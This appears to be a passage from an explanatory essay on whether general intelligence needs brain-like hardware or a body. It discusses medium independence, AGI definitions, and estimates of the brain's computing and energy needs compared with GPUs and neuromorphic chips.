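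Hinton, meanwhile, came to think that digital machines have the better design for learning. In a May 2023 talk, summarised in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), he said that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge. One reason is that digital copies can share what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each process different documents and compute how their weights should change. The system can average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each copy learns from all the documents. This works only because a weight has the same effect in every copy.

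A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only by training a newer machine to imitate its outputs. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) compares this to education and calls it "a slow and painful process". He adds that backpropagation scales much better than any learning method found so far for analog hardware.

Hinton's point affects how one should compare the efficiency of brains and digital hardware. A human brain runs on little energy, but each one needs decades of education, and nobody can copy the result. A large digital model is expensive to train, but its owners can then run as many copies as they have machines for. Digital hardware uses energy to make every chip behave alike, which makes this copying possible. Copying is valuable, and evolution had no way of using it.

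### Is the brain's computation tied to its material?

Some philosophers deny that brain chemistry counts against medium independence. According to Chirimuuta, Zoe Drayson replied in 2025 that the physical properties of neurons obviously affect how the brain processes information, but that a computation is an abstract procedure that isn't inherently tied to neurons. Piccinini (2022), in *Neurocognitive Mechanisms: Some Clarifications*, similarly holds that computation must be medium independent, and that the brain's cognitive processes are largely computational even though some medium-dependent processes affect them. A fever, for instance, might disturb someone's arithmetic without being a step in the calculation.

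The two sides partly mean different things by "medium independence". Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, distinguishes descriptions of abstract objects from descriptions that leave something out. Drayson discusses abstract objects, such as the rules of chess, while Chirimuuta's objection is about scientists' models of the brain, which leave out most of the details.

Chirimuuta adds that even if the brain follows an abstract procedure, running that procedure in any other material may be impractical. She is right that Drayson's reply leaves this open. The abstract procedure that runs Microsoft Word isn't tied to silicon either, but running it on brass gears would be impractical. Drayson and Piccinini defend the claim that a digital computer could in principle compute what a brain computes, which is compatible with the case that general intelligence needs brain-like hardware in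 practice.

### Matching a brain and matching its intelligence

Experiments with simplified models give more direct evidence of how much biological detail a model needs. Chirimuuta herself cites a 2018 study in which Anton Arkhipov and co-authors simulated a circuit in the visual cortex. An extremely simplified version performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. If every detail mattered, we would expect it to have done worse. But this was a single circuit, and its responses to images reveal little about the chemistry involved in learning, where Chirimuuta expects simple models to fall short. Cao doubts that everything a typical brain does can be reproduced, but she is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities, some of which artificial networks already reproduce fairly well.

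A more basic objection is that a machine could match human intelligence without matching everything a brain does. Chirimuuta's conditions require a description that accounts for all the brain's observed abilities. Coffee helps tired people concentrate by blocking adenosine, so a description without adenosine would be incomplete. But a machine doesn't need to respond to caffeine to be as intelligent as a person. A generally intelligent machine can have different strengths and weaknesses from a person and reach its answers differently.

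A chess move is the same whether a voice announces it or a screen displays it, but Cao warns that this doesn't mean the thinking behind it could take place in any material. This objection might seem to make that mistake. The warning is fair if the question is whether a machine thinks as people do. But someone who asks only whether the machine plays well can judge it by its moves, and engineers can produce those by any practical process.

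Saving energy may even be a reason not to imitate the brain. In *The hardware is the software*, Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) agree that the brain's physics shapes its abilities, but infer that engineers should use the different physics of their own machines. Forcing electronics to behave like neurons can waste energy, as would the reverse. The chess computer Deep Blue succeeded with a method that suited digital chips and was not particularly brain-like. Large neural networks, which took some inspiration from the brain, succeeded because GPUs are good at the multiplications these networks require.

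Engineers disagree about how closely hardware should copy the brain. In Physics World's *Experts debate the possible paths to human-like AI* (2022), LeCun suggests that the brain may use spikes for good reasons that don't apply to electronics. Giacomo Indiveri, a neuromorphic engineer, replies that the brain has no separation between algorithm and material, and that engineers should design the two together. But Indiveri recommends modest uses, such as a wristband that monitors health without connecting to a phone. *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026) argues that emulating a brain on GPUs is impractical, but grants that current deep learning may not need brain-like hardware.

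The best remaining argument for brain-like hardware is probably about learning. Chirimuuta notes that artificial networks learn at very different rates from animals. Children need far fewer words than language models do. Digital computers would not be enough in practice if general intelligence required learning from so little experience, and if that learning depended on chemical details that took too much computation to simulate. Neither condition has been shown to hold. The chemistry might implement a learning rule that programmers can write in a few lines, in which case a GPU could use the rule without the chemistry.

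## Whether physical skill counts as general intelligence

A machine that can prove theorems but can't fry an egg is generally intelligent under some definitions and not under others, whatever hardware it runs on. Two people can therefore agree on what such a machine can do and still disagree about whether general intelligence needs a body.

Turing proposed to judge machines by written conversation partly because this draws a "fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* points out that a British report of 1854 had drawn the same line when it recommended written exams for civil servants. Someone who mends a boiler has to work out why it stopped, yet in this tradition they seem less intelligent than someone who writes down what is wrong with it and orders the parts. A definition of intelligence that leaves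 out physical work can therefore leave out some thinking too.

### What the definitions include

Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, has a mathematical version. An agent π gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment whose program is ten bits longer therefore counts about a thousandth as much.

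The formula depends only on the signals that pass between agent and environment, so a machine without a body could qualify as generally intelligent. The environments include simulated kitchens, but a realistic one presumably requires a very long program, which gives it so little weight that skill in it would add almost nothing to the score. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that no machine with finite resources could do well in so many environments.

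Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. If two robots start with the same knowledge, the one that learns to make an omelette in ten attempts is more intelligent by this measure than the one that needs ten thousand. But the definition does not specify which tasks to use. Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles with coloured grids, which a machine can solve without a body.

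Two later definitions address physical tasks explicitly. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A system counts as "Competent AGI" (artificial general intelligence) if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive (non-physical) tasks. It must also be able to learn new tasks, but it doesn't need physical skill, though having it would make the system more general.

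In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the standard for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapt tests that psychologists use on people, and give equal weight to ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory, vision and speed. One version of the psychological theory behind their list, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises, has sixteen broad abilities, including physical ones such as smell, touch and motor skill. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out these physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

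On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since overtaken both. GPT-5 got none of the ten points for storing long-term memories and only three of the ten for speed. It lost no points for having no hands, because the closest thing to a physical task on the list is moving a pointer on a screen.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind, takes a less clear position. Its list of ten mental faculties includes motor control as part of the ability to produce outputs. Legg and two of his co-authors also worked on the 2023 paper that made physical tasks optional. The new paper allows that a system may be intelligent without having every sense. How much weak motor control would count against a system depends on how someone combines the scores.

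OpenAI uses an economic definition in its 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

| Definition | Physical tasks | Could a machine without a body qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Some environments among very many | Yes |
| Chollet | Depends on the chosen tasks | Yes, if the tasks are not physical |
| Morris and colleagues | Optional | Yes |
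| Hendrycks and colleagues | Left out | Yes |
| Burnell and colleagues | Motor control is one ability among many | Unclear |
| OpenAI's charter | Included if people get paid for them | Only if other work makes up most of the value |

The choice of definition can greatly change a machine's score. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) rates computer models for generality and gives sensory and motor abilities half the weight, because of the role the body plays in human thinking. A machine with full marks for everything else and none for those abilities would score 50% on this scale but could score 100% on the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

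Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, object that definitions based on "cognitive tasks" seem to exclude walking and so aren't really general. They accept that if every missing ability counts against general intelligence, humans don't have it either, since people can't navigate by echoes and are bad at chess compared with computers. They would rather measure how quickly a system learns tasks that matter.

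### How much paid work needs a body

Employment figures give a rough idea of whether a machine without a body could meet OpenAI's definition. In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?*, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman (2020) used surveys of what each US occupation involves. They ruled out occupations in which, for example, most people work outdoors every day or handling objects is very important. That left 37% of jobs. These jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46% of wages.

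Suppose a machine outperforms people at all of these jobs and at nothing else. It then covers 37% of jobs or 46% of wages, and neither is "most" of the work. But many of the other jobs include some work at a computer. Nurses update records, for instance, and builders prepare estimates. If the machine could also do a fraction *x* of the remaining work, measured by wages, it would pass the halfway mark when

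46 + 54*x* > 50

so *x* would have to be more than about 7%. If we count jobs instead, the condition is 37 + 63*x* > 50, and *x* would have to be more than about 21%. A machine without a body could therefore plausibly qualify by wages, but less easily by number of jobs.

These figures are only approximate, partly because working from home is not the same as working at a computer. Dingel and Neiman counted nearly all teaching as possible from home, but a machine that teaches small children by video doesn't do everything a classroom teacher does. Wages would also change. If machines made computer work very cheap, that work would make up a smaller share of the value of all work, and a machine limited to it could stop qualifying without losing any ability.

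Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The definition may also matter less to OpenAI now, because its new principles put less emphasis on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The charter sets a higher standard than human intelligence, since no single person outperforms others at most kinds of work.

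### Coffee in a strange kitchen

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed a test that requires a body. A machine has to go into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. It must find the coffee and a mug, work out how an unfamiliar coffee maker operates, and pour water without spilling it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included a harder version, working as a competent cook in any kitchen, among five tasks for general intelligence. The other four, such as turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, don't require a body. Marcus later co-wrote the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves cooking out.

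In *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, Tan and Jaiswal (2023) give a reason to insist on such tests. There is no agreed test for general intelligence, so in practice a machine will count as having it when enough experts are convinced. Neither superhuman chess programs nor language models that passed law exams convinced them. Tan and Jaiswal expected good answers to written common-sense questions to convince some experts but not most, because such questions leave out the complications of real situations. For example, someone wondering whether they can eat a banana may have to consider whose it is, whether it is ripe and whether it is made of wax. Tan and Jaiswal think only a robot that coped with the real world for a long time, in uncontrolled conditions, would convince most experts.

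A long trial in real kitchens would be excellent evidence, because nobody could prepare the machine for everything that might happen. But this is an argument about what would convince people, and a machine can have an ability that it has not yet demonstrated. At least a few experts have also been convinced without seeing a robot. In an article for the University of California, Johnson reports that four academics at its San Diego campus argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence.

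Tan and Jaiswal also answer the objection that moving around is a matter of robotics, not intelligence. They argue that the same reasoning could be used to exclude vision and then language from intelligence, until only abstract planning was left. Decades of work on symbolic AI showed that this oversimplifies the problem. Even a route planner has to know whether a ceiling is high enough and a floor strong enough. This is a good reason to think that a planner needs knowledge of bodies and buildings, but it doesn't show that the planner needs its own body, since it could get the heights and floor loads from an architect's drawings.

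A variant of the coffee test would help separate knowledge from physical skill. The machine could make a video call to a person in an unfamiliar kitchen, who follows its instructions exactly. If the person ends up with a cup of coffee, the machine had the knowledge to find what was needed and make the coffee, and lacked only the physical means. The person would still contribute some skill without noticing, such as judging how hard to grip the mug. That skill requires a body, or at least a robot arm, but it is only part of what Wozniak's test measures. Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish carrying out an action from deciding which action to take.

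### The case of Stephen Hawking

The four San Diego academics also respond to the objection that language models have no body. They give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed for much of his life and communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. He could not have made coffee, but nobody thought him less intelligent for it. If physical skill were part of general intelligence, he would have become less intelligent as his disease progressed.

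This is a convincing reply to anyone who treats the coffee test as a requirement. A defender of the test could say that Hawking still knew how to make coffee and could have told someone else what to do. But the defender would then be accepting the video call as a fair test, which a machine without a body can also take.

Hawking's example is much weaker as evidence that a machine could *become* intelligent without a body. He was 21 when doctors diagnosed his disease, so he had spent two decades walking and handling things. The disease mainly affects the nerves that control muscles, so he could still see, hear and feel. A language model trained only on text has never done any of this. People born with severe physical impairments, whom a later section discusses, are a closer comparison, but most of them also have working senses.

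### Two claims about bodies

People who say that general intelligence needs a body may mean that physical skill is part of general intelligence, or that a machine needs a body to acquire the rest of it, such as common sense or an understanding of causes. Hawking's case counts against the first claim but hardly bears on the second.

Whether physical skill is part of general intelligence depends on how the term is defined, so no experiment could settle it. The most useful definition depends on the purpose. Counting physical skill helps in predicting when machines could run a hospital, but adds little to predicting when they could write most software. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, over half of all wages go to jobs that people can't do entirely from home, and the definition determines whether much of that work counts.

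Whether a machine needs a body to acquire abilities other than physical skill is an empirical question about how intelligence arises. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that it does. Morris and colleagues don't require physical skill for general intelligence, but they leave open whether a machine needs a body to develop it, and suggest that one may be necessary to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks. Ma and Narayanan accept that a machine might need a body only for physical intuition, which they don't consider necessary for intelligence.

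Evidence on whether general intelligence needs a body has to come from tasks that are not themselves physical, so it doesn't matter that a language model can't lift a pan. But suppose language models kept giving bad advice about a sauce that won't thicken, however much they had read about cooking, and similar models gave good advice once they had also learned to control a kitchen robot. That would be evidence that a machine can learn something from having a body that it can't learn from text.

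## How digital computers compare with the brain in computing and energy

The human brain has general intelligence, however broadly people define it, and runs on about 17 watts. Chirimuuta expects a digital copy of the brain to need vastly more power, perhaps an infeasible amount, but gives no estimate. To estimate it, we need to know how much computing the brain does and how much energy a chip would use to do the same.

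### Counting the brain's operations

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on how many floating-point operations a second would be enough to do everything the brain does with information, given the right program. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's standard format.

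The main method is to count the signals that arrive at synapses and multiply by the work each one involves:

1. The brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.
2. A spike reaches each of them between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy. By one calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.
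3. Each arriving spike takes between 1 and 100 operations to imitate. At its simplest, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which is one addition. The higher figure leaves room for the way the effect of a spike builds up and fades, which Sarpeshkar put at 40 operations.

The low figures give 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.1 × 1 = 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, and the high ones give 10<sup>15</sup> × 1 × 100 = 10<sup>17</sup>. The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one because the first two numbers are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the third is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, and these uncertainties multiply.

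This sum leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Simple models of it take roughly 10,000 operations a second per neuron, or about 10<sup>15</sup> for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes how charged atoms flow through the neuron's membrane, takes about a million per neuron, or 10<sup>17</sup> in total. The sum also leaves out learning, the chemicals that spread between cells, and the brain cells that aren't neurons. Carlsmith finds it plausible, but not at all clear, that these would add little.

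Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> are needed. These are one person's judgements, and Carlsmith suspects that the experts who agreed to talk were more open to low estimates than most experts are.

### A network that imitates one neuron

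The low estimates treat a neuron as if it did little more than add up its inputs. To test how much more it might do, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, sent random patterns of spikes to the synapses of a detailed computer model of one large neuron in a rat's cortex. They then trained an artificial neural network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the model would fire.

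A network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate a very simple model neuron. Imitating the detailed neuron took seven layers with 128 channels each. Most of the difference came from NMDA receptors, whose response strength depends on the local voltage, so neighbouring synapses affect one another. According to ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, one cortical neuron is equivalent to about 600 to 900 artificial ones.

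A naive extrapolation from this network to a whole brain gives about 1.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, more than 10,000 times the top of Carlsmith's main range. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the network has 9.2 million adjustable parameters. If each requires a multiplication and an addition every millisecond, one neuron takes about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second. Multiplying that by 86 billion neurons gives the total.

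But the size of the network depends heavily on its design. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes an artificial neuron that has some features of real ones and imitates the same kind of detailed model with only a few thousand parameters. With that neuron, the same rough calculation gives about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. So the first network needed millions of parameters mostly because a general-purpose network is an inefficient way to imitate a neuron.

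The figure may also need adjusting in the other direction. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that models of human neurons are harder for a network to imitate than models of rat neurons. In both cases the network is imitating a computer model, which may itself leave out something important. But nobody knows how much of a neuron's complexity the brain uses.

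Beniaguev and colleagues' study is evidence that neurons can be simplified, although it is also often cited as evidence that they are too complicated for digital machines. Their network predicted the detailed model's spikes very accurately and ran several orders of magnitude faster than that model, which has to solve thousands of equations. The network is a small example of the intermediate description that Chirimuuta doubts exists, though it covers only electrical signals.

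### What today's machines can do

When Carlsmith wrote, a GPU that cost about $10,000 could do around 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, is rated at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and faster chips have since followed it. One H100 reaches Carlsmith's best guess for a whole brain, and a hundred reach the top of his main range. In 2024 the company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, with a combined peak of about 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

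Chips reach these ratings only when data arrive in time, and supplying the data is often harder than doing the calculations. At one byte per synapse, the brain's weights would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the weights would take 1,250 to 12,500 of them.

The chips would also have to read and update those weights quickly enough. *The Dimensionality Gap* assumes that each of 86 billion neurons fires once a second and sends its spike to 7,000 others, and that the computer moves eight bytes for each connection. That comes to 4.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes a second, as much as 1,400 H100s can move at their rated speed. But each neuron's connections are scattered across the memory, and GPUs may reach only 1% to 10% of their rated speed on scattered data, which would raise the number of GPUs needed to between 14,000 and 140,000.

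*The Dimensionality Gap* calls this a barrier. It was a barrier for most of the history of computing, but companies now own clusters of about that size.

### Simulated brains

Researchers have already run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. The largest, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), had 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses and ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The researchers used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each region and how strongly to connect the regions.

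The individual connections were random, and each neuron was a simple unit that adds up its input and fires when the total gets high enough. The synapses never changed, so the simulated brain could not learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought biologists did not yet know enough about it to set its parameters for a whole brain. Fixed random synapses also save memory, because the computer can regenerate a neuron's connections from a formula each time the neuron fires instead of storing them. A simulation that learned would have to store what it had learned. In tests on part of the brain, regenerating connections and using a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original.

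The simulation produced patterns of firing that Feng and colleagues compare with those of a brain at rest, with and without epilepsy. It didn't perform tasks such as recognising a face or answering a question. The main computation took just under 50 minutes, but the researchers don't say how much brain activity it covered, so its speed can't be compared with real time. The machine averaged 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, about 1% of the peak speed of the processors it used.

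An earlier simulation on Japan's K computer took over 40 minutes to produce one second of activity, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). It had 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses.

A team led by Anton Arkhipov and Tadashi Yamazaki prioritized detail over size when it simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. In late 2025, Yamazaki's university in Japan announced the simulation, which had almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* explains that each neuron was a branching tree of many compartments, each with its own voltage. The simulation covered only the cortex at rest. It took about 32 seconds to compute each second of brain activity, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

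We can use this run to estimate the computing speed needed to simulate a human brain at the same level of detail. Feng and colleagues cite a speed of 7.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for the run. The computer would have to be 32 times faster to keep up with a living mouse, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second for each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. This estimate is close to the figure from Beniaguev and colleagues' network, and is probably too high, since most human neurons are outside the cortex and many of those are small and simple.

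### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

More computing power would not be enough to turn these simulations into working minds, because researchers don't know what to put in them. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and any laptop can simulate that many simple neurons. Biologists have had a map of the worm's neural connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes progress since then, including a detailed model of part of the worm's nervous system that controls a simulated body. It also says that large simulations are hard to fit to data from a particular brain.

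Better measurements of the brain might not explain how it processes information. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, the 6502. Although they could record and change every signal in the chip, the methods revealed some interesting patterns but did not explain how it processes information. Oliver Rhodes, a neuromorphic engineer interviewed in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), warns that too much about the brain is still unknown for engineers simply to use it as a blueprint.

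Someone who wants only to match the brain's abilities can avoid much of this problem. Carlsmith compares the task to building a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. The builder can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, without having to reproduce the rivets. That number would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer bricks.

In arithmetic, an extreme case, a computer can multiply two eight-digit numbers in one operation, while a person may need several minutes and billions of neurons. But the brain may do some other tasks about as efficiently as possible, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith. For those tasks, the amount of computing the brain does would be a good guide to how much a machine needs. Estimates based on the brain are therefore most useful for judging how much computing would be enough.

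### Seventeen watts and two megawatts

*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) compares the brain's 17 watts with the roughly two megawatts used by a large computing cluster, and describes the difference as "up to six orders of magnitude". The ratio is about 118,000, which is five orders of magnitude. Chirimuuta quotes the comparison without correcting it. IFLScience's *The human brain runs on 20 watts of power* reports that Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States, draws 20 megawatts, which is six orders of magnitude more than the brain.

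We can't infer much about intelligence from either ratio. A supercomputer may spend the day calculating weather forecasts, which no brain could do, and a cluster that runs a language model answers many people at once. It makes more sense to compare the energy that a machine and a person use for the same task.

### Energy per answer

In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A brain uses that much in about 51 seconds. Suppose the prompt asks for a short letter that would take a person five minutes to write. There are at least three ways to count the energy the person uses:

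| What we count for the person | Power | Energy in five minutes | Compared with the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra energy the brain uses for a demanding task | 0.85 watts | 0.07 watt-hours | 0.3 times |
| The whole brain | 17 watts | 1.4 watt-hours | 6 times |
| The whole body at rest | 85 watts | 7 watt-hours | 30 times |

The first row is based on Jamadar and colleagues' finding that a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%. Most of the brain's energy goes to maintaining its cells and to activity that continues whatever the person is doing. The last row is based on their figure of 20% for the brain's share of the body's energy use at rest. Google's number includes idle machines, so it is fairer to compare it with the energy use of the whole brain or the whole body. In either comparison, the model uses less energy than the person.

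However, the median prompt is probably easy, and a model that works on a hard problem for hours uses far more energy than one that writes a letter. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, 41 times as much as a brain, so a model running on one at full power would have to finish a task more than 41 times faster than a person to use less energy than the person's brain. Large models need several GPUs, although those GPUs usually serve many users at once. For difficult work, either the model or the brain could use less energy.

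Training a model takes additional energy. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model it released in 2024, took 30.8 million GPU-hours. At 700 watts per GPU, that is about 21.6 gigawatt-hours. A brain that runs on 17 watts for 20 years uses about three megawatt-hours, so the same energy could run about 7,200 brains from birth to adulthood. The number is somewhat lower if we include the rest of the body, which a growing brain needs. Newer models have probably taken more energy to train.

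But a model is trained once, and all its copies use the result. Spread over 100 billion answers, the 21.6 gigawatt-hours used in training adds about 0.22 watt-hours to each. This would roughly double the energy of an answer like Google's, but the total would still be less than a brain uses in two minutes. The comparison also leaves out the energy used in evolving the brain. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped the brains children are born with, and nobody knows how to count the energy that took.

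### How much better chips could get

Physics sets a minimum for the energy a computer needs when it throws information away. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is

1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules

At its rated speed, an H100 draws 700 watts and does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so it uses 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation. One 16-bit operation consists of many small logical steps. If we assume these erase about 1,000 bits in total, the minimum energy for erasing them is 3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> joules, and the chip uses over 200,000 times that. If the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it uses about 6,000 times the minimum for each one.

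So the laws of physics would allow digital chips to become more efficient than the brain, but engineers may not be able to build such chips. The minimum leaves out the energy needed to move data, and *The Dimensionality Gap* puts recent improvements in energy efficiency at only 10% to 15% a year. At 15%, a hundredfold improvement takes 33 years.

Landauer's limit also applies to the brain, whose 17 watts can erase at most about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. If every step in the brain's computing erases at least one bit, the brain can't take more steps than that. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that a machine would need more operations than this kind of limit suggests, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. A computer might need several operations to imitate one of the brain's steps, but the limit still gives some reason to think that a simulation with vastly more operations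 would mostly be reproducing details that the brain doesn't use for thinking.

### Infeasible or only expensive

We can put rough numbers on Chirimuuta's argument. The table shows how much power GPUs as efficient as the H100 would need to simulate the brain at different levels of detail. The figures for chemistry and for single molecules come from a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Carlsmith cites.

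| What the machine has to do | Operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Match the brain's abilities, Carlsmith's best guess | 10<sup>15</sup> | 700 watts |
| Match them, top of Carlsmith's main range | 10<sup>17</sup> | 70 kilowatts |
| Simulate every neuron in as much detail as the mouse cortex | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.4 gigawatts |
| Simulate the brain's chemistry | 10<sup>25</sup> | 7 terawatts |
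| Simulate single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 18,000 times the output of the Sun |

These figures assume that the chips run at full speed. Simulations of spiking neurons fall far short of that, partly because data has to be moved. Feng and colleagues reached 1% of full speed, and at that rate the power needed could be up to a hundred times higher. *The Dimensionality Gap* estimates that emulating a brain on digital chips would take between 60 kilowatts and 6 megawatts. The upper figure is probably too high, because the paper assumes that an H100 does only about a hundredth of its rated operations.

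Even 6 megawatts would cost $600 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. That is far more than most people earn in an hour, but a large company could easily afford it. Several companies have announced data centres that will draw a gigawatt or more. One of these could perhaps power a single brain simulated in as much detail as the mouse cortex, if the simulation ran efficiently, but this would be a very expensive way to get the work of one mind.

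Simulating the brain's chemistry is infeasible at present. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. This implies that world electricity use averages a little over three terawatts, less than half of what the simulation would need. If general intelligence required that much detail, Chirimuuta would be right about today's digital hardware. But better chips could greatly reduce the power needed, so the claim would still not hold in principle.

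Nothing so far suggests that general intelligence requires brain-like hardware. The models that solved open problems in mathematics in 2026 ran on conventional hardware without simulating any brain chemistry. Chirimuuta reports a fear that larger models will need a new energy source, such as cold fusion. Growing demand for electricity may well slow AI companies down, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. But this is a limit on how quickly they can expand and how many machines they can run.

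A digital general intelligence could be affordable for a laboratory and still use far too much energy to be as common as people are. A billion machines at 700 watts each would take 700 gigawatts, over a fifth of the world's electricity, while a billion brains run on 17 gigawatts. At 70 kilowatts each, the machines would need more than 20 times as much electricity as the world generates.

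## What neuromorphic chips have been shown to do

If general intelligence on GPUs would use too much electricity to become as common as people, engineers could try to build it on more efficient chips, and neuromorphic chips are the obvious candidates. They also let us test the stronger claim that general intelligence needs brain-like hardware. If it does, we might expect chips that copy some feature of the brain to have shown abilities that GPUs lack. So far, their successes have mostly been savings of energy or time on small tasks.

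### How a spiking neuron computes

Most neuromorphic chips run networks of very simple artificial neurons that send spikes. A common type, the integrate-and-fire neuron, stores a single changing number, which engineers call its voltage. Time passes in steps, and at each step the neuron does the following:

1. It adds up the weights of the synapses where a spike has just arrived.
2. It adds the total to its voltage.
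3. If the voltage has reached a fixed threshold, the neuron sends a spike and subtracts the threshold from its voltage. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Suppose the threshold is 10, and the neuron has two inputs, A with a weight of 6 and B with a weight of 3.

| Step | Spikes arriving | Voltage after adding | Output | Voltage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 9 | None | 9 |
| 2 | A | 15 | Spike | 5 |
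| 3 | B | 8 | None | 8 |
| 4 | A | 14 | Spike | 4 |
| 5 | B | 7 | None | 7 |

The neuron fires twice. An ordinary artificial neuron could get the same answer in one calculation. A and B each sent three spikes, so it would calculate 3 × 6 + 3 × 3 = 27, divide by the threshold and round down to 2. The spiking neuron never multiplies, and it adds only when a spike arrives. In many versions the voltage also leaks away between spikes, as in a real neuron, so inputs have more effect when they arrive close together.

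### Chips that wait for spikes

Loihi 2, a research chip that Intel introduced in 2021, has 120 small processors called neuro-cores. Each has its own memory and can simulate up to 8,192 neurons, according to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message to the cores that hold the neurons it connects to. Each of those cores looks up the weights of the connections in its own memory and adds them to the voltages of the receiving neurons. A core fetches weights only when a message arrives, so a network in which few neurons fire needs little energy.

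The chip still differs from a brain in several ways. It is entirely digital, and its cores wait for one another at the end of each time step. Users can program the neurons to behave in many ways, and a message can carry a number of up to 32 bits instead of a plain spike.

The largest neuromorphic systems combine hundreds or thousands of chips.

| System | Builder | What it copies from the brain | Scale |
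|---|---|---|---|
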